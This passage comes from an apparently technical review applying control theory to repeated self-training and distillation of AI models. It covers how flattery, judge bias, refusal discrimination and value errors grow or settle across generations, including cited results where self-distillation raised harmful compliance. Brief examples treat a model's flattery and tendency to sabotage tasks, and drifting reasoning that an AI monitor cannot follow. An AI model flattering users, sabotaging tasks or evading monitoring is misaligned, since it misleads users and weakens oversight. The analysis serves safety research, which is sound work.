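Errors in measurement also limit what correction can achieve. Sontag studies gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, when the estimated direction of improvement is wrong by an amount u. For the cost x²/2, a step of size λ moves x to x − λ(x + u). If x = 0.1 and u = −0.2, the new value is 0.1 + 0.1λ, so a step of any size moves x further from the minimum at 0. Under technical conditions, Sontag proves that gradient descent is input-to-state stable, so a small enough error in the estimate leaves only a small error in the result. By analogy, a developer who corrects a lineage with a biased evaluator should not expect the error to fall below a level that depends on the bias.

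### Changing the training recipe

These tests become harder to pass when the loop changes between generations. In the flattery example, errors grow when the original recipe alternates with a reversed one, although each is stable alone. The original matrix of influences has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). The reversed recipe uses its transpose, with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5), so flattery adds to scoring bias instead of the other way round, perhaps because developers train the judge on the model's own answers. The table shows how one error changes as the two recipes alternate.

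| Generation | Recipe just used | Flattery | Scoring bias |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | bias feeds flattery | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | flattery feeds bias | 1 | 4.25 |
| 3 | bias feeds flattery | 9 | 2.13 |
| 4 | flattery feeds bias | 4.5 | 19.1 |
| 10 | flattery feeds bias | 406 | 1,721 |

Two generations together multiply the error by the matrix with rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4.25), whose larger eigenvalue is about 4.49. Each recipe makes the error grow temporarily, and this growth would die away if that recipe continued. But the switch comes while the error is still large and feeds that error into the other component.

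To rule this out, a developer needs a common Lyapunov function, one V that falls under every recipe in use and therefore along every lineage, whatever the order of the recipes. This pair has no such function, because V would have to fall along a sequence in which the error grows without limit. If the cross-influence were below 0.75 instead of 2, each recipe would shrink the ordinary length of every error, so length itself would be a common Lyapunov function. Switching less often also helps. If each recipe runs for at least five generations before a switch, each run reduces any error to at most 63% of its starting length, but four generations would be slightly too few.

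As models become more capable, a self-improvement loop changes even if developers keep the same recipe. A more capable model writes different data and may find new ways to satisfy a judge, so influences measured in one generation may not hold in the next. A common V would have to decrease under every set of influences that future models might have, which requires limits on those influences before the models exist. As with contraction metrics, V may change over time, provided its weights stay within fixed limits.

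Experiments confirm that the training method can determine whether a tendency grows. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), traits that researchers planted in a model persisted or decayed when each cycle restarted from the original model. The traits reliably grew when preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, continued from one cycle to the next.

### A model of repeated distillation

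Some loops have several possible endpoints, and the starting model determines which one a lineage reaches. The starting models that lead to a given endpoint form its basin of attraction. Some alignment researchers claim that corrigible systems, which accept and assist correction, lie in a broad basin around good values. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (Du, Yi and colleagues, 2026) fully works out a much narrower case, in which each model learns from its predecessor when to answer a request and when to refuse.

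Their theory, which borrows from statistical physics, divides requests into ordinary and hazardous ones. Reliability R is the probability that a model answers an ordinary request, and safety S is the probability that it refuses a hazardous one. The ability to tell the two kinds apart is

K = logit(R) + logit(S), where logit(u) = ln(u/(1 − u))

A model with K = 0 refuses ordinary and hazardous requests equally often. With K = 3.47, a model could answer 85% of ordinary requests and refuse 85% of hazardous ones. It could instead refuse 95% of hazardous requests, but it would then answer only 63% of ordinary ones. Moving along this trade-off changes the model's overall tendency to refuse but does not change K.

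The loss rate a and the teacher's influence γ (gamma) determine how K changes between generations. The loss rate is the fraction of the teacher's K that a new student lacks before it learns from the teacher, for example because the student is smaller. The teacher's influence measures how strongly training pulls the student toward the teacher's responses. When γ is small, training shifts the student's log-odds of answering a request by about 2γm, where m is the probability that the teacher answers minus the probability that it refuses.

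In the simplest case, models have no overall leaning, so R = S and each logit equals K/2. For ordinary requests, m is then tanh(K/4), where tanh is a function that is close to its argument for small values and levels off at 1. For hazardous requests, m is −tanh(K/4). The teacher therefore raises both logits by 2γ tanh(K/4), which adds 4γ tanh(K/4) to K. The student started with (1 − a)K, so the net change is −aK + 4γ tanh(K/4). Treating the generation number l as continuous gives

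dK/dl = −aK + 4γ tanh(K/4)

For small K, tanh(K/4) is about K/4, so the right-hand side is about (γ − a)K. If γ is below a, K shrinks from any positive value, because tanh(K/4) never exceeds K/4 when K is positive. K² is then a Lyapunov function, and every lineage loses its discrimination. If γ is above a, a small positive K grows until the loss balances the teacher's contribution. The table gives the outcomes for a = 0.05.

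| γ | Final K | Final reliability and safety |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.04 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 3.16 | 83% |
| 0.10 | 7.66 | 98% |

When γ exceeds a, the final K is the same for every first teacher with a positive K. If the first teacher's K is negative, meaning it refuses ordinary requests more readily than hazardous ones, the final K has the same size but is negative. The boundary between the two basins of attraction is K = 0.

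The loss can be so slow that a test of one or two generations could easily miss it. With γ = 0.04, a lineage at K = 3.47 loses about 0.06 of K in one generation, which is less than half a percentage point of reliability and safety.

### When the first teacher must exceed a threshold

In the general case, models may lean toward answering or refusing. Let r be half of logit(S) − logit(R), so that a positive r means a leaning toward refusal. Du and colleagues assume that every student has the same leaning before it learns from its teacher. When the teacher's influence is weak, r stays close to this value, and K follows

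dK/dl = −aK + 4γ sinh(K/2)/(cosh(K/2) + cosh r)

Here sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine, and setting r = 0 gives the simple equation. The fraction equals R + S − 1, which is the rate at which the teacher answers ordinary requests minus the rate at which it answers hazardous ones. This difference is small for a teacher that refuses nearly everything, so students learn to tell the two kinds of request apart only if the teacher already does so fairly well.

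This produces three regimes. The equation gives the approximate boundaries below for r = 3, a leaning so strong that a model with K = 0 would refuse 95% of all requests.

| Teacher's influence | Fate of discrimination |
|---|---|
| γ below 2.7a | K falls to 0 whatever the first teacher |
| γ from 2.7a to 5.5a | K survives only if the first teacher's K exceeds a threshold |
| γ above 5.5a | K survives if the first teacher's K is positive |

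The threshold regime exists only when cosh r is above 2, which means the leaning r is more than about 1.32 in either direction. A model with K = 0 and r = 1.32 refuses about 79% of requests. The three regimes meet at this leaning when γ = 1.5a. With weaker leanings, discrimination is either lost or kept, and the boundary is γ = a cosh²(r/2), which equals a when r = 0.

In one example of the threshold regime, with r = 3 and a = 0.3γ, the threshold is at about K = 5. If K starts above the threshold, it converges to about 13, and the final model answers 97% of ordinary requests and refuses nearly all hazardous ones. If K starts below the threshold, it falls to zero, and the final model refuses 95% of both ordinary and hazardous requests. That model is useless, but it would score 95% for safety on a benchmark with only hazardous requests.

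A threshold also makes some losses permanent. Suppose a lineage has settled near K = 13, and developers temporarily switch to much smaller students. If K drops below 5 before they return to the old recipe, that recipe will no longer restore it. A single bad generation could have the same effect. The distance to the threshold may therefore matter more than the error floor, and a developer who has seen only healthy generations cannot measure that distance directly.

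Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction to weak influence in an October 2026 follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*. They assume that a smaller student starts with both its teacher's K and its teacher's leaning reduced by a fixed fraction. Discrimination can survive only if this fraction is below tanh γ/(1 + tanh γ). For small γ, this limit is close to γ, as in the simple case. The limit never reaches one half, so no finite amount of teacher influence can preserve discrimination if every student starts with less than half of its teacher's K.

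When the loss is below the limit, discrimination survives if the first model answers more than half of ordinary requests and refuses more than half of hazardous ones. A model that refuses 98% of hazardous requests but answers only 37% of ordinary ones has a K of about 3.4, but its descendants would end up with a K of 0, refusing both kinds of request equally often and more than half the time. Yi and colleagues also consider students that start from the same fixed state in every generation. There is then only one endpoint, and the first teacher has no lasting effect, so whether a threshold exists depends on how developers initialize each student.

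### Evidence for the distillation model

The direct support comes from data on refusals by fixed models. Du and colleagues took twelve points from a graph published by Jain and colleagues, who had trained one Llama 3 8B model to produce a special refusal marker and then varied the probability at which the marker triggered a refusal. Across these settings, safety ranged from 71% to 98% and reliability from 37% to 92%, but K stayed near 3.47, with a standard deviation of 0.16. In a version trained with extra examples of harmless requests that resemble hazardous ones, K was higher, as expected if such training improves discrimination, but also varied more, with an average of 4.47 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Yi and colleagues add a second system, based on GPT-4o-mini, for which K averaged 4.23 with a standard deviation of 0.46.

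These fits only approximately support the trade-off between reliability and safety. They are weaker evidence for the underlying physics, because any classifier produces the same curve if its scores for the two kinds of request follow logistic distributions of equal width. The fits do not test the three regimes, since no model in the data learned from another. Yi and colleagues present their results on many generations as predictions, and no experiment has yet measured K along a lineage.

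Experiments that track only refusals of harmful requests cannot fill this gap. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports that, during 500 steps of self-training, refusal rates in three models fell from 96–99% to around 70–75% and leveled off. This drop could reflect a partial loss of discrimination or only a change in leaning, because the settings with 98% and 71% safety in the data from Jain and colleagues have almost the same K. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed lineages for ten generations, but they tracked a planted preference for owls.

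Yi and colleagues predict that if students start as exact copies of their teachers, so that nothing is lost, a model that is right more than half the time on both kinds of request will move toward perfect reliability and safety. A result from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, is hard to reconcile with this prediction. They repeatedly trained two models to imitate themselves on harmful prompts that the models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher copy received one additional word, "Excellent". Compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 26% to 94% in one model and from 31% to 97% in the other. The experiment does not clearly refute the theory, because it did not measure K and the theory does not account for the added word. But in the theory, a teacher that refuses can only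 make its student more likely to refuse, and something else evidently outweighed that effect in these models.

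## One model trained on its own output

When a model trains on its own output, the result depends mostly on what else enters the training loop. Including human data in every generation pulls successive models toward that data. Without it, slight preferences in the learner or the judge can determine what the models eventually become.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

A bank whose model predicts that a borrower will default may charge that borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. The model then helps to create the data for its own retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, work out when repeated retraining of this kind settles. Let θ (theta) stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. The next model minimizes its average loss ℓ on those data:

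θ_(n+1) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data points z from D(θ_n)

The result depends on three quantities.

| Quantity | Requirement for all parameters θ, θ′ and data points z, z′ |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity ε | D(θ) and D(θ′) are at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart |
| Strong convexity γ | ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖² |
| Joint smoothness β | The slope ∇ℓ changes by at most β‖θ − θ′‖ when only θ changes, and by at most β‖z − z′‖ when only z changes |

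The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one into the other. Strong convexity means that the loss has a single, clearly curved minimum. (The γ here is unrelated to the teacher's influence in the distillation model.)

A change of size r in the current model shifts the data by at most εr, which changes the slope of the next model's loss by at most βεr. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most βεr/γ. By Banach's theorem, retraining therefore converges to a single stable point if

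ε < γ/β

All three assumptions matter. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a linear loss, βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and every outcome y equal to ε times the current θ. The minimum is always at one end of the range, so retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Neural networks generally lack strong convexity, and *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes that assumption by defining sensitivity differently. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the sensitivity assumption can fail too, because the data often jump when people act on whether a prediction passes a threshold, and there may then be no stable point.

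A stable point is also not necessarily the best one. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts flips of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Retraining follows the rule θ_(n+1) = μ + εθ_n, which is the simple recurrence with a gain of ε and a disturbance of μ. When both are 0.2, θ settles at 0.25. But the model's loss on the data it causes is lowest when θ is 0.33, because more extreme predictions make the coin more predictable. Using that criterion to choose a model of people's behavior might favor one that makes people more predictable, so the stable point may sometimes be preferable.

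### Mixing real and synthetic data

A model that learns only from its own output narrowly fails the condition for convergence. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the average of its outputs, and the loss is (z − θ)²/2. Then β and γ are both 1, and ε is also 1 because the data shift exactly as far as the model does. The gain is therefore 1, so each successor copies its predecessor, including its errors. If a share w of the data comes from a fixed source instead, the sensitivity ε falls to 1 − w and the loop contracts.

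Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove a similar result for models that generate images or other complex data. Let λ be the ratio of synthetic to real data in each generation. Their condition is

λ(1 + Lη/α) < 1/2

Here η is the distance between the real data and the closest fit the model can achieve, α is the curvature of the training objective at that fit, and L is a bound on how much the curvature varies between data points. If the condition holds and the first model is close enough to the best fit, the lineage converges to that fit. Training on real data alone would lead to the same place, so the synthetic data do no lasting harm. The real data can be the same in every generation.

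The condition allows at most one third of the data to be synthetic, even for a model that can fit the data perfectly (η = 0). *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) removed this cap, requiring instead that Lη < α and λ < α/(2Lη). If Lη/α is 0.2, the original condition allows a synthetic share of up to 29%, and the newer one allows up to 71%. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates them may still be stable, and both apply only near the best fit.

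Bertrand and colleagues' experiments with image models are consistent with this. Every model that trained only on its own output got steadily worse. One diffusion model remained stable on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when trained on equal amounts of real and synthetic data, although the original condition does not cover that mixture. On a set of face images, the same type of model was stable only when λ was below about 0.5. The theory also predicts an error floor with finite samples, because each generation adds some sampling and optimization error.

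### An anchor with its own bias

In these theorems, the real data define the target. Human data are a less reliable guide to values, since people flatter one another and raters make mistakes. Let w be the share of anchor data, which come from outside the loop, and b the value error that a model would have if it learned from the anchor alone. Suppose that the two sources affect the successor in proportion to their shares, and that the loop without an anchor has a gain of g. Then

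e_(n+1) = (1 − w) g e_n + w b

The loop is stable if (1 − w)g is below 1, which means that w must exceed 1 − 1/g. For g = 1.1, the anchor's share has to be above about 9%. The error floor is

e* = wb/(1 − (1 − w)g)

For g = 1.1 and b = 0.03, the outcomes are as follows.

| Anchor share w | Overall gain | Error floor | Generations to halve the distance to the floor |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1.045 | none | never |
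| 10% | 0.99 | 0.300 | 69 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.050 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.033 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.030 | immediate |

With an anchor share of 20%, the floor is 0.05, which is worse than the anchor's bias of 0.03 because the loop takes in a small bias from the anchor in each generation and amplifies it before the next. A share of 10% passes the stability test but is nearly useless, because the floor is ten times the anchor's bias. If g were 1, the floor would equal b for any positive w, and if the loop repaired errors by itself (g below 1), the floor would be below b.

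Any disturbance d from the model's own data raises the floor further, by d/(1 − (1 − w)g). At a 20% share, a disturbance of 0.01 raises the floor from 0.05 to about 0.13. So in this example, a developer with a fairly good anchor would gain more from reducing the disturbance than from perfecting the anchor. Proportional mixing is an idealization, since a few hundred memorable examples might affect a model more or less than their share of the data suggests.

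### Convergence to the learner's prior

Without an anchor, the learner's own tendencies can determine the endpoint. The clearest theory of this comes from research on iterated learning, the process by which languages change as each generation learns from the one before. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) assumes that every learner starts with the same prior, which is the probability it gives each possible language before hearing any sentences. The learner hears some sentences, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule to get the posterior, samples a language from it, and produces sentences for the next learner.

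They prove that the chance of finding a given language in a late generation converges to its prior probability. The first language makes no difference in the end, and neither does the number of sentences that each learner hears. (The theorem excludes cases where a lineage can get stuck in one language forever.)

The same mathematics applies to a lineage of models that are either candid or flattering. Suppose the learner's prior probability of candor is 0.3, a candid model gives candid answers 90% of the time, and a flattering model gives them 10% of the time. The first model is candid, and the table shows the probability that a later model is also candid.

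| Generation | Each learner sees 1 answer | Each learner sees 3 answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

More data slows the loss of candor but does not prevent it. Each generation shrinks the distance to the prior of 0.3 by 40% with one training answer and by 11% with three, so the model ends up at the prior whatever the developers intended. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that lengthening the training sessions slightly over time can stop this loss.

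The result changes if learners choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking one at random in proportion to its probability. Griffiths and Kalish show that the endpoint then depends on the amount of data as well as the prior. In the example with one answer, each learner would believe whatever that answer suggested, and in the long run half the models would be candid. If the prior for candor were 0.05, a single candid answer could never outweigh it, and every model after the first would be flattering. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines which of the two ways language models choose, since the standard result assumes random picks from a shared posterior.

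Language models are not ideal Bayesian learners, but Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply the theory to them by assuming that a model approximates Bayesian inference when it learns from examples in its prompt. Under that assumption, repeated self-training steadily amplifies the biases in the model's prior. If this is roughly right, developers might be able to estimate where self-training would lead without training anything. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) estimates a model's prior by repeatedly feeding its outputs back to it in prompts.

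Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested the comparison by training models. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. They scored how systematically similar meanings took similar forms. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the first passages were artificially regular, it started at 0.52, rose slightly and fell to 0.33. One would expect such similar endpoints if the base model acts as a prior, though Guo, Wu and Yiu claim only a structural correspondence with the Bayesian theory. The early rise, like the temporary growth in the flattery example, could mislead anyone who tests only a few generations.

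The score held up when a larger model kept the 70% of passages that best conveyed their content, judged by tests such as question answering and summarization, but not when the 70% was chosen at random.

### Model collapse

Guo and colleagues also found that rare forms disappeared before common ones, a typical sign of model collapse. In theory, the main cause is sampling error. A behavior that appears in one of every 1,000 texts has about a 14% chance of being absent from a sample of 2,000. If it is absent, a successor trained only on that sample has no examples of it to learn from. Careful conduct in unusual emergencies could be lost this way even if no one selects against it.

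Bertrand and colleagues prove that collapse is certain for a simple model. The model is a bell curve that is refit in each generation to samples from the previous one, and its typical spread shrinks toward zero. After 100 generations, the average standard deviation falls to about 6% of its original value with 10 samples per generation, and to about 78% with 100 samples.

Much depends on whether each generation's output replaces the older data or joins them. A one-number model shows why. Suppose each batch of data has the same size and the model equals the average of its training data. If new data replace old, all the sampling errors add up, so after n generations their variance is n + 1 times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, batch n is only one of n + 1 batches, and its error counts for only 1/(n + 1). The total variance is then

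1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(n + 1)²

times that of the first model, which never exceeds 1.65. This agrees with the theoretical literature that Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, summarize, in which errors stay bounded if the real data remain in the training set.

Accumulation protects less well against a bias that points the same way every time. Suppose every model shifts its own output by d in the same direction. The table shows the total bias under three policies.

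| Generations | Replace old data | Accumulate all data | Replace, but keep 20% real data |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 20d | 2.6d | 4.0d |
| 100 | 100d | 4.2d | 4.0d |

The accumulated bias keeps growing because real data become an ever smaller share of the total, but it stays below the level for a fixed 20% share of real data until the 82nd generation. If the loop amplified errors, with each batch showing 1.1 times its model's error, an initial error would grow by about 30% in 20 generations of accumulation, compared with almost sevenfold under replacement. Accumulation may therefore be enough for a short lineage, but a fixed share of real data gives a firmer guarantee for a long one.

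### Reused sampling noise

All these results rely on the assumption that each generation's output is a fresh random sample. Liu and Han found that ordinary software settings can violate this assumption. Language models choose each word partly at random, and developers often fix the "seed" that determines the random draws so that they can repeat an experiment exactly. In vLLM, a program for running language models, setting one seed for a whole batch gives every prompt the same draws, and reusing that seed in the next generation repeats them.

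Liu and Han had models continue 4,200 prompts, kept 2,100 of the continuations, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. After three generations, they measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. This share was at least 0.98 before training. The results for one small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, follow.

| | Same draws in every generation | New draws in every generation |
|---|---:|---:|
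| All prompts share the draws | 0.152 | 0.955 |
| Each prompt has its own draws | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Diversity collapsed only when the draws were both shared and repeated. In a simplified account by Liu and Han, a word with probability p and random draw x appears in a fraction exp(−x(1 − p)/p) of the texts, so a lower draw favors the word. With x = 0.1, a word with a probability of 5% appears in 15% of the texts. If training moves the word's probability halfway to that share, it rises to 10%. Repeating the same draw raises it to 25% and then 50% in the next two generations. With this draw, a word's probability rises toward 100% if it starts above about 2.7% and falls toward zero if it starts below.

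Reusing the same random draws keeps random errors from partly canceling across generations, and training also amplifies whatever those draws favor. The effect continues after the reuse stops. When Liu and Han switched to separate draws for each prompt after three generations, the phrase that had taken over still appeared in 46% of the texts.

The experiments used models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, mostly with one run per condition. The effect did not appear at a lower temperature, which makes sampling less random. However, Liu and Han also found signs of the same duplication in the released data of a published study of a 27-billion-parameter model. They measured repeated phrases, not values. Still, a developer who sees a trait grow from one generation to the next should probably rule out repeated seeds before attributing the growth to the training method.

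### When the model scores its own answers

Self-rewarding training replaces human judgements with the model's own. In the version that Fu and colleagues analyze, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

r_n(y | x) = log π_n(y | x)

A model thus earns more for answers that it already considers likely. Fu and colleagues measure its lack of confidence by the policy condition number κ (kappa), the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If that probability is always 0.5, κ is 2. If the model is always certain, κ is 1. They prove that after T rounds

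κ_T ≤ U + q^T(κ_0 − U), with q roughly 1/(1 + √(Nc))

where U is a fixed level, N is the number of examples per round, and c is the lowest probability that the model ever gives its top answer, for any prompt in any round. With N = 10,000 and c = 0.01, q is about 1/11, so a poor start soon stops mattering. This explains why several rounds can succeed where one would not. A single round can fail when κ_0 is as large as the number of examples.

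The theorem concerns the model's confidence in an answer, regardless of what that answer is. In the idealized update, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability raised to some power above 1. Suppose the power is 2 and a prompt has two possible answers, one honest and one flattering. Two lineages start with slightly different preferences between them.

| Round | Honest answer, lineage A | Honest answer, lineage B | κ in both lineages | Gap between lineages |
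|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.92 |

The two lineages move apart even though the condition number κ falls identically in both, and one of them becomes almost entirely flattering. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds aim only at internal consistency, not at any external preference. They also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. That is true when the flaw is low confidence, but a confident preference for the wrong answer gets stronger.

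The guarantee also depends on c, which covers future rounds, and on the assumption that the model can represent the ideal update exactly. It does not directly cover systems where a model writes a verdict on each answer. Such a judge could prefer answers the model rarely gives, so the outcome could be better or worse.

### When people choose the outputs

Human selection puts outside information into the loop, but the endpoint then depends on what the selectors like. Users of image generators often see four pictures and keep one, and the chosen pictures later enter training sets. Ferbach and colleagues model this by drawing K outputs and letting a person choose among them, with the chance of choosing x proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much people like x. For large K, the next generation's probabilities are

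p_(n+1)(x) = p_n(x) e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_n)

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are flattering, and people's liking for flattery adds 0.5 to r. Each generation then multiplies the odds of flattery by e^0.5, or about 1.65. A mild preference in each choice is therefore enough to make about 94% of the answers flattering after ten generations.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in general, the average of e^r rises in every generation by an amount proportional to its variance, until only the best-liked outputs remain. After n generations with large K, the model is the same as one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a penalty of strength 1/n for departing from the first model. This equivalent penalty weakens with every generation, even though no one chooses to reduce it.

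Adding real data limits how far the model moves, but also changes where it ends up. When people select the outputs used for training, even a model that matches the real data perfectly moves away from it, because people prefer some of its outputs to others. If they choose among K outputs and the ratio λ of selected to real data is below 1/(K − 1), the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real data, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)). For a choice among four pictures, this condition requires more than 75% of the training data to be real.

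Experiments on CIFAR-10 repeatedly trained an image model on pictures of its own that a simulated selector favored. When the selector favored airplanes, the model produced almost nothing else after ten rounds. When it favored pictures that a classifier recognized with confidence, the categories became increasingly unequal, even though the selector had no explicit preference for any of them. When the training data was two parts real to one part selected, the categories stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

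*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect the loop when someone selected the training data maliciously. People's preferences may also change through contact with a model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) includes this feedback and finds that it changes where the loop can end up, with a risk that both preferences and diversity drift. Approval could then rise steadily even as the model moved away from what its users originally wanted. The same paper proposes steering the endpoint by deliberately choosing the reference data and their share.

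### Limits on language drift

The training method also affects whether people can still read what a model writes. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) compare supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example texts, with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which it earns a reward for a correct final answer. They define language drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of a model's reasoning and answers from human language.

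Supervised fine-tuning puts a finite limit on drift, because the model has to keep fitting a fixed set of texts. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) sets no limit, because the reward depends only on the answer, and the reasoning before it can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the reward. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. They don't quantify the loss, which may be negligible for many tasks.

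The limit for supervised fine-tuning applies to one fixed set of texts. In a lineage, each model writes new texts for the next, so the limit can rise with every generation. An anchor prevents this by keeping a share w of the training texts human in every generation. If each model also fits its training texts exactly, every human text keeps at least w times its original probability, so the drift can never exceed ln(1/w). This is about 1.6 for w = 0.2 and 4.6 for w = 0.01. A later stage of RLVR would remove the guarantee.

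In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, RLVR caused more drift than supervised fine-tuning when the base model did not already have the ability being trained. Separate runs from the same model on the same data also drifted in different ways. If this continues in stronger systems, a model might be unable to follow the reasoning of another model it is supposed to monitor, even if both were trained from the same base model on the same tasks.

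## Small-gain conditions for several models and judges

Many development loops contain several systems. One model may write training data while another scores answers, and each may later learn from the other's work. Engineers have a test for such loops that needs only the largest factor by which each part can multiply an error. If the product of these factors around the loop is less than 1, errors stay bounded.

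### The small-gain theorem

This result is the small-gain theorem, which Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved for a very broad class of feedback systems. The gain of a part is the smallest g for which, with some fixed b,

size of output error ≤ g × size of input error + b

for every possible input. The amount b is error that the part adds by itself. The theorem covers parts that are nonlinear or change over time, as long as the bounds keep holding.

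Suppose that an AI judge scores the answers used to train each new model, and that developers update the judge with the current model's output. Let e_n be the model's value error and j_n the judge's error, with

j_n ≤ 0.6 e_n + 0.02

e_(n+1) ≤ 1.2 j_n + 0.01

Putting the first bound into the second gives

e_(n+1) ≤ 1.2(0.6 e_n + 0.02) + 0.01 = 0.72 e_n + 0.034

The loop gain is therefore at most 0.72 and the disturbance at most 0.034, so the error floor is at most 0.034/0.28, or about 0.12. Only the judge's gain varies in the table below.

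| Judge's gain | Product of the gains | Bound on the model's long-run error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | none |

The guarantee no longer holds once the judge's gain reaches 1/1.2, or about 0.83, and it is already nearly worthless at 0.8. Halving the judge's gain from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the bound more than halving the error the judge adds by itself, which would lower the bound only to about 0.08.

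Training enlarges the judge's error by up to 20% in this example, but a gain above 1 in one part does not by itself mean that errors grow around the whole loop. It may only reflect the choice of units. On a scale that doubles every judge error, the judge's gain would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 and the training gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, but their product would still be 0.72.

The argument also works when part of the system depends on several earlier rounds. For example, if the judge learns from the last ten models, its error might depend on the worst of them, so the simple recurrence no longer applies. Let E be the largest model error so far. Either E is the initial error, or E is at most 0.72E + 0.034 and therefore at most about 0.12. So no later model's error can exceed the larger of the initial error and about 0.12.

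### Gains that depend on the size of the error

A judge may overlook slight flattery but notice gross misconduct, so a single number can describe it poorly. In 1994, Jiang, Teel and Praly extended the theorem to gains that are curves. If γ_J(s) bounds the judge error that a model error of size s can cause, and γ_M does the same for the effect of judge error on the next model, the basic requirement is

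γ_M(γ_J(s)) < s for every s above 0

This inequality is not enough to ensure input-to-state stability. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005) explain in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* that the condition must still hold when each gain is enlarged by a margin that grows without limit as the error grows. In their counterexample, each of two parts passes on s(1 − e^(−s)) when the other's error is s. This is always less than s, but the difference vanishes for large s. A steady disturbance of 0.034 can hold both errors at 5, and one of 0.00045 can hold them at 10. An ever smaller disturbance can thus sustain an ever larger error, which input-to-state stability rules out.

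Curved gains can also keep errors bounded in a loop that fails the linear test. Suppose the judge's gain is 0.9, but the model can never add more than 0.1 to the judge's error because the judge detects serious misconduct. The judge's error is then at most 0.12. Small errors may still grow, but the next model's error is at most 1.2 × 0.12 + 0.01, or about 0.15.

### When the test fails

A product of gains above 1 does not prove that errors grow. Each gain is the largest factor by which one part of the loop can multiply an error, and two parts may reach their largest factors on different errors. Suppose a judge inherits 0.9 of a model's flattery and 0.3 of its tendency to sabotage tasks, while training multiplies the judge's error about flattery by 0.4 and its error about sabotage by 1.2. The largest factors are 0.9 and 1.2, so the product is 1.08 and the loop fails the test. Yet a full pass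 multiplies each error by 0.36, so both shrink.

The theorem also ignores the sign of feedback. Suppose a model would keep half of its error e in the next generation, and an overseer then changes the error by 0.8e. If the change opposes the error, the next error is 0.5e − 0.8e = −0.3e, which overshoots zero slightly but shrinks quickly. If the change has the wrong sign, the error grows to 1.3e. The small-gain test gives the same result in both cases. Because the model keeps half of each past change, a steady change builds up to 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times its size, so the loop gain is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. This exceeds the test's limit of 1, so the test can't guarantee that the error shrinks, even when the feedback corrects it.

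The small-gain theorem also requires each part to be stable by itself. A model that keeps all of its error unless corrected has no finite gain, because even a small error added in every generation would accumulate without limit. An overseer who removed half the error in every generation would make the loop stable, but the theorem could not show this.

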